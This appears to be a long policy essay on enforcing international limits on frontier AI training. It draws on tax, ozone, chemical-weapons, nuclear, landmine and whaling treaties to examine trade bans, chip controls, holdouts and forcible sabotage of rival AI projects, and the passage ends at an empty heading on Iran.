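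Exemptions can also lead companies to move real operations. The minimum tax lets a company keep paying less than 15% on part of its profits if it has enough staff and equipment in the low-tax country. Alstadsæter and colleagues warn that this rewards companies for moving production there. An AI agreement that exempted existing foreign data centres would give developers a reason to set up data centres abroad before it took effect.

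Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that companies can exploit differences between countries' rules, but that the market fragments if each country closes itself off to prevent this. These problems may push countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, though he expects competition over AI to make even that difficult.

### When one leak is enough

A tax system can work despite a lot of avoidance. If half of the profits shifted to tax havens are brought back, governments recover roughly half of the lost revenue. But a single training run that produced an AI system nobody could control might be enough to cause all the damage.

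How much worse this makes a leaky agreement depends on how common dangerous runs would be without it. If such runs happen independently, at an average of m per decade, the chance of at least one in a decade is

P = 1 − e⁻ᵐ

Suppose an agreement cuts the average number of dangerous runs per decade by two-thirds, as the exchange of bank data did for hidden wealth. If the average would have been three, it falls to one, but the chance of at least one run falls only from 95% to 63%. If the average would have been 0.3, it falls to 0.1, and the chance falls from 26% to 10%. Imperfect enforcement therefore works almost as well as it does for tax while few outsiders are able and willing to do a dangerous run, but much less well once many are.

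Tax officials also had more time than AI regulators may have. The OECD began its programme against profit shifting in 2015, and the minimum tax first applied nine years later, in 2024. If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, it will fall almost 20,000-fold in nine years.

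## Can trade restrictions and supplier controls replace universal membership?

Under the global minimum tax, a haven that refuses to tax a company can't shield it, because another country collects the money. An AI agreement could also try to work without a holdout's consent. Trade restrictions would make staying out expensive, which may persuade some states to join. Supplier controls would deny outsiders the means to do the forbidden work, so a state without chips couldn't train a frontier model even if it still wanted to.

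### How a trade ban can make joining the better choice

In an ordinary agreement to supply a public good, each state does better by staying out, whatever the others do. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that a ban on trade with outsiders can change this. The ban cuts members off from most of their trade when few states have joined, but it cuts outsiders off from most of theirs once most states have joined. Past a tipping point somewhere in between, every remaining state does better by joining.

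In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) model five identical states that each choose whether to contribute to a public good. A state that contributes gives each of the five, including itself, 2 units. A state that doesn't contribute keeps 5 units for itself, so contributing leaves it 3 units worse off. Free trade with each partner is worth 3 units. Members of the agreement trade freely with each other, as do outsiders, but tariffs between the two groups eliminate the gains from trade.

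| Other states that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 22 | 13 |

If three other states are in the agreement, a state that joins gets 17 units: 8 from four states doing their share and 9 from trade with the three other members. If it stays out, it gets 14: the 5 it keeps, 6 from the three members' efforts, and 3 from trade with the only other outsider. With only two others in, staying out is better by 15 to 12.

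The same logic works for states of unequal size. A state gains by joining if

T(members) − T(outsiders) > c

where T is the value of its trade with each group and c is what it gives up by accepting the limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a possible host for AI training has trade worth 10 units with the United States and its allies and 8 with China, and that accepting the limits costs it 3. If only the American group has joined, the host would gain 10 − 8 = 2, which isn't enough. If China joins too, the host would gain 18. A trade threat by one great power can therefore fail against a small country that would give in at once to both.

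The threat can also backfire. Each of the five states gets a payoff of 22 if all of them join and 17 if none do. But if only two join, each member gets 7 and each outsider gets 15, so every state is worse off than with no agreement.

This risk is greater under a weakest-link rule. Suppose each state gains 10 units, but only if all five hold back. Once three others have joined, a state still does slightly better by joining than by staying out (9 against 8), so the tipping point barely moves. But if the fifth state refuses to join whatever it loses, the four members get 9 each, compared with 17 without an agreement. A trade ban can help produce universal membership under this rule, but it can't make up for a state that will not join.

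### Retaliation and coordination

The example assumes that outsiders retaliate with their own tariffs. Some economists who model "climate clubs", groups that would tax imports from countries without a carbon price, assume that outsiders agree in advance not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg think such a promise isn't credible, and they show that retaliation raises the tipping point or removes it.

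States can also aim their retaliation where it will hurt a government politically. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) gives the example of a dispute over American steel tariffs, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) had ruled illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that President Bush needed to win in the next election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. An excluded state that members want to buy from or sell to could choose its targets in the same way.

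Barrett and Dannenberg tested their game on students in Germany, who played for money in groups of five. In one version, a single player could impose the link between trade and the public good on the whole group. In another, the link took effect only if the number of players who voted for it passed the tipping point, and those players then had to do their share for five rounds.

When trade was worth 3 units per partner, 19 of the 20 groups tried the link in each version. Fifteen succeeded when one player could impose it, and nearly all succeeded when it needed a vote. The gap was wider when trade was worth only 1 unit per partner, which raises the tipping point from three members to four. All 20 groups tried the link when one player could impose it, but fewer than half succeeded. When it needed a vote, only three-quarters of the groups tried it, and all of those succeeded.

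Everyone in these groups could see that all five would gain by cooperating, yet many groups still ended up with an outcome in which everyone lost. We can't infer from students' behavior what governments would do about AI, but a government that restricts trade first and looks for partners afterwards takes the same risk.

### Why every country joined the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is Barrett's main evidence that the mechanism works in practice. Article 4 forbids parties to trade in these chemicals with non-parties, or to import products containing them, such as refrigerators, from non-parties. It exempts any non-party that the parties judge to be complying fully with the treaty's limits, so a country can avoid the ban without joining, but only if it complies.

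The treaty also limits each party's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. This stops a party from replacing its own production of the chemicals with imports, and it reduces what factories outside the treaty can earn. An AI agreement could copy this with a rule against using models trained above the threshold, wherever they were trained. A developer that moved abroad would then lose its customers at home.

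Twenty-four countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every UN member later ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. As countries joined, the refrigerant market open to the rest shrank until they had little choice but to join too, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Barrett and Dannenberg cite statistical work by Wagner, who found that early adoption by some countries caused others to adopt, as would happen with a tipping point.

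The threat was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out. They worried that production would move to non-parties, and the trade ban prevented this. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) says that the restrictions never had to be imposed. That is a sign of success, but it also means nobody has seen how they would work against a government determined to stay out.

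The treaty had other advantages. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists a danger people could understand (skin cancer), scientific agreement about the cause, reasonable substitutes, and benefits that outweighed the costs for most countries. Some influential states had reason to act even if no others did. Barrett grants much of this, calls the starting conditions unusually favourable, and adds that the companies that made the old chemicals were also best placed to sell the new ones.

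Payments also helped persuade countries to join. India, which planned to expand its production of CFCs, resisted at first. In 1990 the parties agreed that rich countries would pay into a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs of complying, and India joined two years later. The fund had received over $2.5 billion by 2009. In Barrett's view, the payments kept developing countries from losing by joining, while the trade ban penalized them for staying out. The evidence can't separate the two effects cleanly, but India's case suggests that the ban alone would have worked more slowly or less completely.

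The most serious difference is that AI has no substitute. A refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food as cold as one with the old coolant. A developer under a cap on training has nothing to sell in place of the more capable model it didn't build, and a government that wanted that model for its army has nothing to use instead. The cost of restraint, c in the formula, could therefore be far higher for AI.

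The negotiators had also planned to ban goods made with the controlled substances but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, which look the same as boards cleaned any other way. Experts decided that such a ban was impractical, and the parties never adopted it. The Montreal Protocol worked without the ban, but it might be harder for an AI agreement to work without a similar one, because much of what AI contributes to a product leaves no trace in it.

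### Chemical weapons and nuclear supplies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, restricts trade according to how useful a chemical is for weapons and how much industry needs it. Parties may not send nerve agents such as sarin to non-parties. Since 2000, the treaty has also banned trade with non-parties in a second group of chemicals, including thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint pen ink. For a third group that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, an exporter needs only a certificate from the non-party's government promising peaceful use. The parties were due to consider tighter rules for this group after five years but never banned the trade.

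Nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. For most of them, its restrictions on trade with non-members were one more reason to accept a treaty that required little of them, and American chemical companies lobbied for ratification partly because they feared for their exports. But Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out, and all three have treated membership as a security question. Syria stayed out for 16 years and joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, when the United States was threatening to bomb it. The trade restrictions seem to have worked on states that did not strongly want chemical weapons, which are also the states that pose the least risk to an agreement.

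The Nuclear Suppliers Group tries to deny outsiders the means to build weapons. It began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its members agree on legally non-binding rules for exporting nuclear materials and equipment. From 1992, members required most customers that weren't recognised nuclear powers to accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities.

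India never accepted that condition. It had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states give up nuclear weapons, and it tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. Yet the group exempted it in September 2008. The United States, which wanted India as a partner and a customer, overcame objections from several smaller members. India kept its weapons and agreed to inspections of its civilian facilities only. China later sold more reactors to Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, and said that an agreement made before China joined the group covered them.

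The controls probably made weapons slower and more expensive to build, but India held out and eventually got supplies on better terms than the group's rules allowed. This is a discouraging precedent for an AI agreement that relies on waiting for holdouts to give in, because a large country that is useful enough to one of the suppliers can wait for better terms.

### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues want to use trade to enforce common rules on civilian AI. Their plan has five steps:

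1. States agree on minimum standards and create an international organisation to check them.
2. The organisation certifies countries, and each country's own regulator deals with the companies there.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones.
4. They can also stop exporting chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
5. After some time, a country has to have these bans in its own law to keep its certificate.

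The fifth step gives each member a reason to enforce the ban. Without it, each would prefer to keep trading while the others enforce the ban. Suppose a member's AI trade is worth 2 units with an uncertified neighbour and 10 with certified countries. If the member ignores the ban, it keeps the 2 units, but under the fifth step it loses the 10. Trager and colleagues point out that countries would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

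The threat of losing AI trade would work less well on a very large member. If the United States kept trading with an uncertified partner, the other members would have to cut off AI trade with the United States, which would probably hurt them more than the original breach. The global minimum tax had the same problem and ended with an exemption for American companies.

Trager and colleagues also leave out AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. They expect arms control to be slower and think that serious risks will appear first in the private sector. The plan could make many countries useless to a company looking for a lenient host, but it would not restrain a government that runs its own project and calls it military.

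**Tracing the AI.** The import ban would be easiest to apply to AI services sold over the internet. A regulator can ask the provider which model it uses and where that model was trained, and block the service if the answers are unsatisfactory. But the provider can lie. Experts may be able to infer something about a model's origin from its weights, as a former OpenAI researcher tried to do with Chinese models, but a company that sells access to a closed model doesn't have to show anyone the weights.

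A ban on AI services looks practicable to measure and enforce, but a ban on everything that AI helped to make does not. If engineers use an uncertified model to improve the shape of a car door, a customs officer can't tell by inspecting the door. Barrett raises a similar problem for carbon, since making two identical products in the same country can cause very different emissions. The Montreal Protocol's experts gave up on a simpler version of this task.

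WTO rules generally forbid members to ban one another's goods or to treat some members' goods worse than others', with exceptions for protecting human life and health and for essential security interests. Services have separate rules with similar exceptions. Governments already use the security argument to justify export controls on chips.

The closest precedent for a ban on uncertified countries may be a dispute over shrimp. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that didn't require their boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but found that the ban discriminated unfairly. One complaint was that the ban shut out even shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from uncertified countries. The United States changed its rules and made a serious effort to negotiate with the exporting countries, and in 2001 the Appellate Body accepted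 the revised ban.

Certifying countries regardless of how individual companies behave could invite the same complaint. A careful developer in an uncertified country would lose its market because of its government. An agreement could reduce the problem by letting the developer submit to foreign inspection, but its government would then have less reason to seek certification.

Barrett and Dannenberg call the WTO's position on trade penalties in climate agreements ambiguous, but read past rulings as more favourable to joint measures than to unilateral ones. A ban negotiated by dozens of countries would therefore be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one imposed by the United States alone. WTO law may also matter less than it used to, because the Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, after the United States had blocked new appointments. A government that loses a case can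 now appeal to a body that is unable to hear it. A ban that broke the rules could therefore stay in place, but the countries it hurt would feel entitled to retaliate.

### Chips in exchange for oversight

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Countries would regulate large training runs, and an international agency would check that they did. A country without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced chips.

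Belfield would build this up gradually. Each advanced chip would first get a unique number in a registry. Inspectors would then track chips from owner to owner and carry out random audits. Newer chips would include hardware features to support these checks, and eventually access to chips would depend on the agency's safeguards. He thinks the whole arrangement may take years or decades, though export controls provide a start.

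The tracing problem doesn't apply to chips, since a customs officer can find a chip in a crate. Chips are also easier to control than nuclear equipment in one important way, because fewer companies supply them. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers, but only one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain.

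With so few suppliers, a single defection does more damage. The United States had to persuade more than forty other governments to exempt India, but it may not need anyone's agreement to exempt a favoured customer from controls on Nvidia's chips. It has already let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of chips, and has both loosened and tightened its controls on China within a single year. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban protected members' industries, whereas a ban on chip exports would require members to give up very profitable sales. A ban on foreign AI services would remove competitors to domestic AI companies, so governments are likely to find it easier to keep than a ban on chip exports.

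An agreement could make defection harder by requiring several suppliers to approve each exemption. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands each control part of the supply chain for Nvidia's chips, so any of them could in principle hold up a sale it thought reckless. But Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands might not want to hold up a sale that the United States supported, because they rely on it for their defence.

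Belfield's figures are also for frontier training runs. He assumes that more compute will continue to drive progress and takes 10^26 FLOP as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny. A run of that size needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. He acknowledges that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved a great deal or if training could be spread over many sites. Because better methods let a country do more with the chips it already has, denying it new ones mainly delays its progress.

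### Denying help as well as hardware

Under MIRI's draft agreement, members would stop exporting AI chips and the inputs for making them to outsiders, and would refuse to import AI services from them. Scher and colleagues add visa bans and general economic sanctions for states that still refuse to join. States that join could use AI infrastructure for permitted purposes.

The draft's ban on helping forbidden projects abroad applies to engineers wherever they work, just as the minimum tax applies to a company wherever it operates. It restricts access to expertise, which a chip ban does not. An outsider with enough hardware would still lack most of the people who know how to use it.

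Member states could most easily deter people from taking AI expertise to a non-member if those people have family, property or a pension in a member state. The non-member's own nationals would be harder to deter. A researcher who has spent ten years at an American company can go home, where the government may welcome their knowledge and refuse to extradite them. Members could make it harder for such people to leave, but that would severely restrict people who have done nothing wrong.

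All of this pressure has a limit. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the host would lose 18 units if both great powers stopped trading with it, and 3 if it accepted the limits. If its government believed that only its own advanced AI could save it from a dangerous neighbour, the loss from accepting might be 30, and it would stay out even if every other state joined. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions that have badly damaged its economy.

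A security guarantee from a powerful member could do more than any sanction to persuade a country to accept limits, because it would make restraint less risky. Scher and colleagues mention security among the benefits that members might offer. South Korea and Taiwan both gave up nuclear weapons programmes under pressure from the United States, which was also helping to defend them. The United States could make a similar offer to several of the ten possible hosts for frontier training, but not realistically to Russia.

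Russia also shows how sanctions lose force once they have been used. Its trade with Western countries has fallen greatly since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the United States already denies it advanced chips, so another Western trade ban would take away little. Its trade with China is now much more valuable, so the strength of a trade threat would depend mostly on whether China joined the agreement and was willing to enforce it.

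Malaysia is close to the opposite case. It hosts data centres for the investment, sells to both great powers, and has no known plan to build a frontier model for its own use, so it would lose very little by refusing to host forbidden training. Trade pressure should work well there, and may not be needed.

Barrett notes that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe, since carrying them out hurts the members too. A ban on selling chips to a country hurts a few companies, but a ban on all trade with India would hurt nearly everyone. India's government would know that the members might not go through with it.

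### Is it a cartel?

States without chips or frontier developers may see these plans as a way for rich countries to keep a valuable technology for themselves. The complaint has some force, because the countries that could deny chips to the rest are largely the ones whose companies lead in AI.

It applies most strongly to Belfield's full proposal. Besides the Secure Chips Agreement, he describes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and their companies would carry out frontier training together. He thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large companies or single nations. A country that couldn't import advanced chips, and saw the suppliers using them to build ever more capable systems, might disagree.

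Members of MIRI's proposed agreement would also have to stop doing what they deny to others. They would still keep the best existing models and most of the world's chips, and the United States and China would keep control through their executive council. Trager and colleagues want both frontier and non-frontier states on the board of their proposed organisation from the start.

Countries can care as much about who makes a decision as about the decision itself. Barrett recalls that when Britain took climate change to the UN Security Council, many countries without a seat there were angry and wanted the General Assembly, where each country has a vote, to deal with it. He thinks that trade penalties could start a trade war if they back an agreement that other countries consider unfair. In his account, the Montreal Protocol's trade penalties were legitimate because every party had a say in them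 and poorer countries had their costs paid.

Compensating countries with computing power might not be very expensive. If members gave 100 countries the use of 1,000 H100s each, in monitored data centres, the chips would cost about $3.1 billion at the price MIRI's team uses. They would make up about 0.5% of those sold by the end of 2025. At eight H100s per copy, each country could run 125 copies of a large open-weight model, which would be enough for many hospitals, schools and ministries.

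But a country that uses a data centre abroad can lose access overnight, so the countries that members most wanted to win over would have good reason to ask for chips on their own territory. Members would probably prefer to keep the chips at home, because a country that hosted them could expel the inspectors and use them for prohibited training. A thousand H100s could reach MIRI's prohibition threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days.

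## Do holdouts weaken restraint among the states that joined?

A country with no large data centre and no prospect of building one could still damage an agreement by refusing to join. Such a country adds almost nothing to the risk in the worked example with ten capable states, but that example assumes that members keep their promises whatever outsiders do. Governments usually accept limits on condition that others do the same, so a prominent refusal may make them doubt the agreement.

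### How restraint could unravel

Suppose a company in a country outside the agreement sells an AI service that members have forbidden their own companies to build. Businesses in member countries complain that they are losing customers, and opposition politicians ask why their country is holding itself back. The outsider's gain may be small, or advertised but not real, but voters can't easily check. As support for the agreement falls, one government leaves, and the remaining members have two outsiders to worry about.

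In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled riots by assuming that each person joins in once enough others have. A similar model can describe how states leave an agreement. Ten states might differ in how many others each needs to see holding back before it will do the same. The first needs none, the second needs one, and so on up to the tenth, which needs all nine. If all ten join, every state is satisfied. If the second state stays out, the tenth sees only eight others and leaves. The ninth, which needs eight, now sees seven and leaves too, and so on until only the first state remains. But if the tenth state had needed only eight others, none of the nine that joined would have left.

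Whether the second state owns any chips makes no difference in this model. The model also treats every state as equally important to every other, which is less realistic because governments watch some countries much more closely than others.

Holdouts can also discourage other countries from joining. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that even harmless holdouts cost members money, because members have to monitor them, and small countries can least afford this. The team expects the United States and China to do much of the early monitoring, which would make it cheaper for small countries to join.

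### How norms spread without everyone

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink were more hopeful. In 1998 they argued that an international norm, a shared standard of how states should behave, starts with campaigners who persuade a few governments. Once enough governments have adopted it, the rest follow quickly, often without pressure from their own citizens, and eventually hardly anyone questions it. The later governments adopt it because they want to look legitimate, fit in with countries they consider their peers, and think well of themselves.

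Women's suffrage followed this pattern. About twenty states adopted it in the eight decades before 1930, and some 48 more did so in the next two decades. Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that the tipping point rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted a norm. They also thought it mattered whether the adopters included critical states, meaning those without which the norm can't achieve its purpose or those whose moral standing influences others. They offered this as a tentative hypothesis and said that nobody had explained why norms tip when they do.

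A third of the UN's 193 members is about 65 states. The 22 leaders who endorsed the September 2026 statement on AI amount to about a third of that number, and they don't include the leaders of the United States or China, the two states most critical to a limit on training. Finnemore and Sikkink also cite research suggesting that norms spread most easily when they protect innocent people from bodily harm with an obvious cause. Campaigners against landmines could show photographs of injured children, but a training run above 10^24 FLOP has no visible victim, at least until something goes wrong.

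### Landmines

Finnemore and Sikkink use the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines as one example. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. The United States, Russia and China refused. Petrova, who studied this treaty and the later ban on cluster munitions, argues that opposition from great powers can even help a new norm spread when campaigners and leading states are promoting it.

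Some holdouts changed their behaviour anyway. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and barely used them for decades afterwards, and the legal trade almost disappeared. But holdouts could easily reverse these changes. In November 2024 President Biden agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which had joined the ban.

Then Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty. Their exits took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They are five of the six NATO members that border Russia by land, and the sixth, Norway, stayed. Ukraine, which the treaty didn't allow to leave during a war, declared that it was suspending its obligations.

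Russia was already outside the treaty when those five countries joined it between 2003 and 2012, so its absence alone had not deterred them. The threat changed when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines there on a huge scale. The governments that left said they needed every available means of defending their borders. Countries far from Russia mostly stayed in, even though Russia was still outside the treaty.

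This only partly fits the idea of unraveling. Russia, the holdout, was a rival of every country that left, and it was using the banned weapon nearby. But those countries might have left even if Russia had joined and then broken its promise, because they were responding to its army as well as its absence from the treaty.

### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model AI treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003. No other member left in the next twenty years, so holdouts don't always make members leave.

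Some rivals of the holdouts stayed out too, though. Pakistan offered to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if India did, but India refused and neither joined. When India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Pakistan tested its own less than three weeks later. Brazil and Argentina also stayed out while they were suspicious of each other's nuclear programmes. They agreed to inspect each other in 1991, and Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

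Egypt ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981, although its neighbour Israel had not joined and was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Egypt has stayed in the treaty but refuses to accept stricter inspections, citing Israel's position as a reason. Arab governments have complained about Israel's position at the treaty's review conferences for decades, and disagreement over it helped prevent the 2015 conference from reaching a consensus. A holdout can therefore weaken an agreement even if no member leaves, by making members unwilling to strengthen it. This would be serious for an AI agreement, which may have to tighten its thresholds every year as training methods improve.

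In South Korea, a holdout has visibly affected public opinion. Polls regularly find that around 70% of South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons, and in January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said publicly that it might build them if the threat from North Korea grew. Three months later he reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in return for a greater say in American planning for nuclear war. Domestic support for restraint had fallen much as the argument predicts, but the government could rely on its alliance with the United States. North Korea had also come under heavy sanctions, so its exit from the treaty was hardly an attractive example.

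### Whaling

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling starting in 1986. Norway filed an objection, which exempted it from the ban while it remained a member, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and returned ten years later with an exemption. Japan left in 2019, after the commission rejected its proposal to allow some commercial whaling again.

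None of these countries was responding to a dangerous rival. Iceland and Japan wanted to hunt whales, and would have wanted to even if Norway had stopped. Japan's departure didn't make Australia or Britain reconsider. Neither had a whaling industry left to protect, so another country's hunting cost their businesses nothing.

The whaling countries also follow the commission's rules in part. Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic when it left the commission, and says it sets its quotas using a method the commission developed. Whalers killed more than 60,000 whales a year in the early 1960s, and Norway, Japan and Iceland together now usually kill about a thousand or fewer. A few holdouts can hunt at that level without undoing what the other countries have achieved, but one dangerous training run might undo what limits on AI had achieved.

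The departures and near-departures from these three treaties suggest that a holdout weakens restraint mainly among states that fear it or compete with it, and mainly when those states would lose a lot by giving up the activity. Three treaties are too few to establish a rule. If China refused to limit frontier training, the United States would probably not join, but few governments would notice if Bermuda refused.

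### "Others will not stop"

That last possibility dominates the American debate. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that agreements on AI safety "will never bind illiberal nations", and that if the United States accepted limits, other countries would use the time to catch up with it or overtake it. They think governments cheat on treaties when their security is at stake. Checking an AI agreement would also require deep access to models, data and code, which rivals are unlikely to grant one another. They mention that China refused to sign even a non-binding document on military AI.

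McBride and Thierer make a good case against the United States stopping alone and hoping that China follows. But most people who want a pause want a mutual one, as Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out. The campaign group Pause AI, for instance, asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign. If China refused, the pause would not start, and the United States would not have given up its lead.

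Claiming that others will not stop can also help make it true. Suppose two governments would each prefer a joint halt to a race, but would rather race than halt alone. If each expects the other to continue, both will race, and each can then cite the other as proof that it was right. When people in Washington argue that China will never stop, they give Beijing a reason to expect that the United States won't either.

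In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to improve AI more slowly. His plan included cooperation with China, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies, and backed restrictions on its access to chips. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* says that neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the plan. Trump objected that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold China back and keep it out of global AI governance.

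The export controls were meant to make a slowdown safe for America, but they also gave China a reason to see a slowdown as part of the race. If restraint means accepting permanent inferiority, China may well prefer to be a holdout.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. That commitment didn't depend on what competitors did, and the company replaced it in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

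The new policy commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

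One careless competitor close to the frontier is therefore enough to remove both commitments, however careful the other companies are. An executive defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Some critics asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't, as Zvi summarises in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. On that view, Anthropic's own example weakens other companies' restraint.

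Anthropic still showed some restraint after losing the commitment. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought it appropriate, and in November it did so to a limited extent. It paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed training its next model by six weeks, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January (Business Today, *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

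So a company that had abandoned an unconditional promise restrained itself nine months later, without waiting for its competitors. But the restraint was modest, because smaller-scale research continued and six weeks is short compared with the roughly six months by which MIRI's team thought Chinese companies were behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". His company's behaviour suggests that a competitor who won't stop limits how much others will restrain themselves, more than whether they will do so at all.

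### Does racing bring security?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes that a country gains by abandoning safety rules when its rivals have none. He rejects three assumptions that he says this view depends on: that the extra speed produces a lasting lead, that the rules would have slowed innovation a lot, and that the lead makes the country safer.

On the first, he cites a measure by which the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that drops its safeguards therefore takes on a lasting risk to gain a lead of a few months. On the second, he argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, though much of the research he relies on is about environmental regulation. On the third, he argues that deregulation helps attackers obtain dangerous capabilities and pushes developers to deploy systems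 they can't control. If each country copies the other's deregulation, both become less safe.

The third point is the strongest argument against the claim that restraint is pointless. A government that feared an uncontrollable system more than it valued winning would have a reason to hold back even if a rival stayed outside the agreement, though it would still have to worry about what the rival was building.

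Abiri mainly defends rules such as liability, risk assessments and the screening of DNA orders, which let companies keep improving their models. A cap on training, by contrast, is meant to slow developers down. His evidence on shrinking gaps also raises a problem for a cap, because if leads disappear within months, a country that stops while its closest rival continues will lose its lead within months too.

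## Could a coalition stop a holdout by force?

MIRI's team doesn't require every country to join its proposed agreement, partly because members would sabotage or destroy a dangerous AI project that a non-member refused to stop. Governments have tried similar measures against the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. North Korea has about 50 nuclear weapons, while Iran, as far as is publicly known, still has none.

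### From sanctions to air strikes

The draft by Scher and colleagues lets a member act on credible evidence that any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. Members should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, unless there is no time. After that, a member may sabotage the project with cyber operations, seize its chips, or use military force to disable the hardware.

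The draft forbids members to use these powers to take territory or change a government. A member that acts must state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the executive council reviews the action afterwards. If the council finds the action unnecessary or excessive, it can call for sanctions against the member responsible. A country that leaves the agreement can still be targeted, and has 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters.

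The draft makes it procedurally easier to attack a suspicious site than to inspect one. An attack needs no advance approval, while a surprise inspection of a member's site needs a consensus of the executive council, which at first means both the United States and China must agree. Scher and colleagues hope the council will rule quickly enough for members to wait, but accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

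### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that much of this would happen without an agreement. If a state came close to building an AI that could dominate its rivals or escape its control, the rivals would sabotage the project. Since every state can expect this, none should try to build one. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed.

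Their escalation ladder starts with spying and covert sabotage, then rises to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. A state could try to protect its project by building underground, but they estimate that this would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. To keep the standoff stable, they want rivals to make clear which actions would draw which responses, build data centres away from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

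MAIM applies most directly to great powers that can sabotage each other. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't trust deterrence to work on terrorists or other unpredictable actors, and would keep chips and dangerous models away from them instead.

### What sanctions, sabotage and strikes did to Iran

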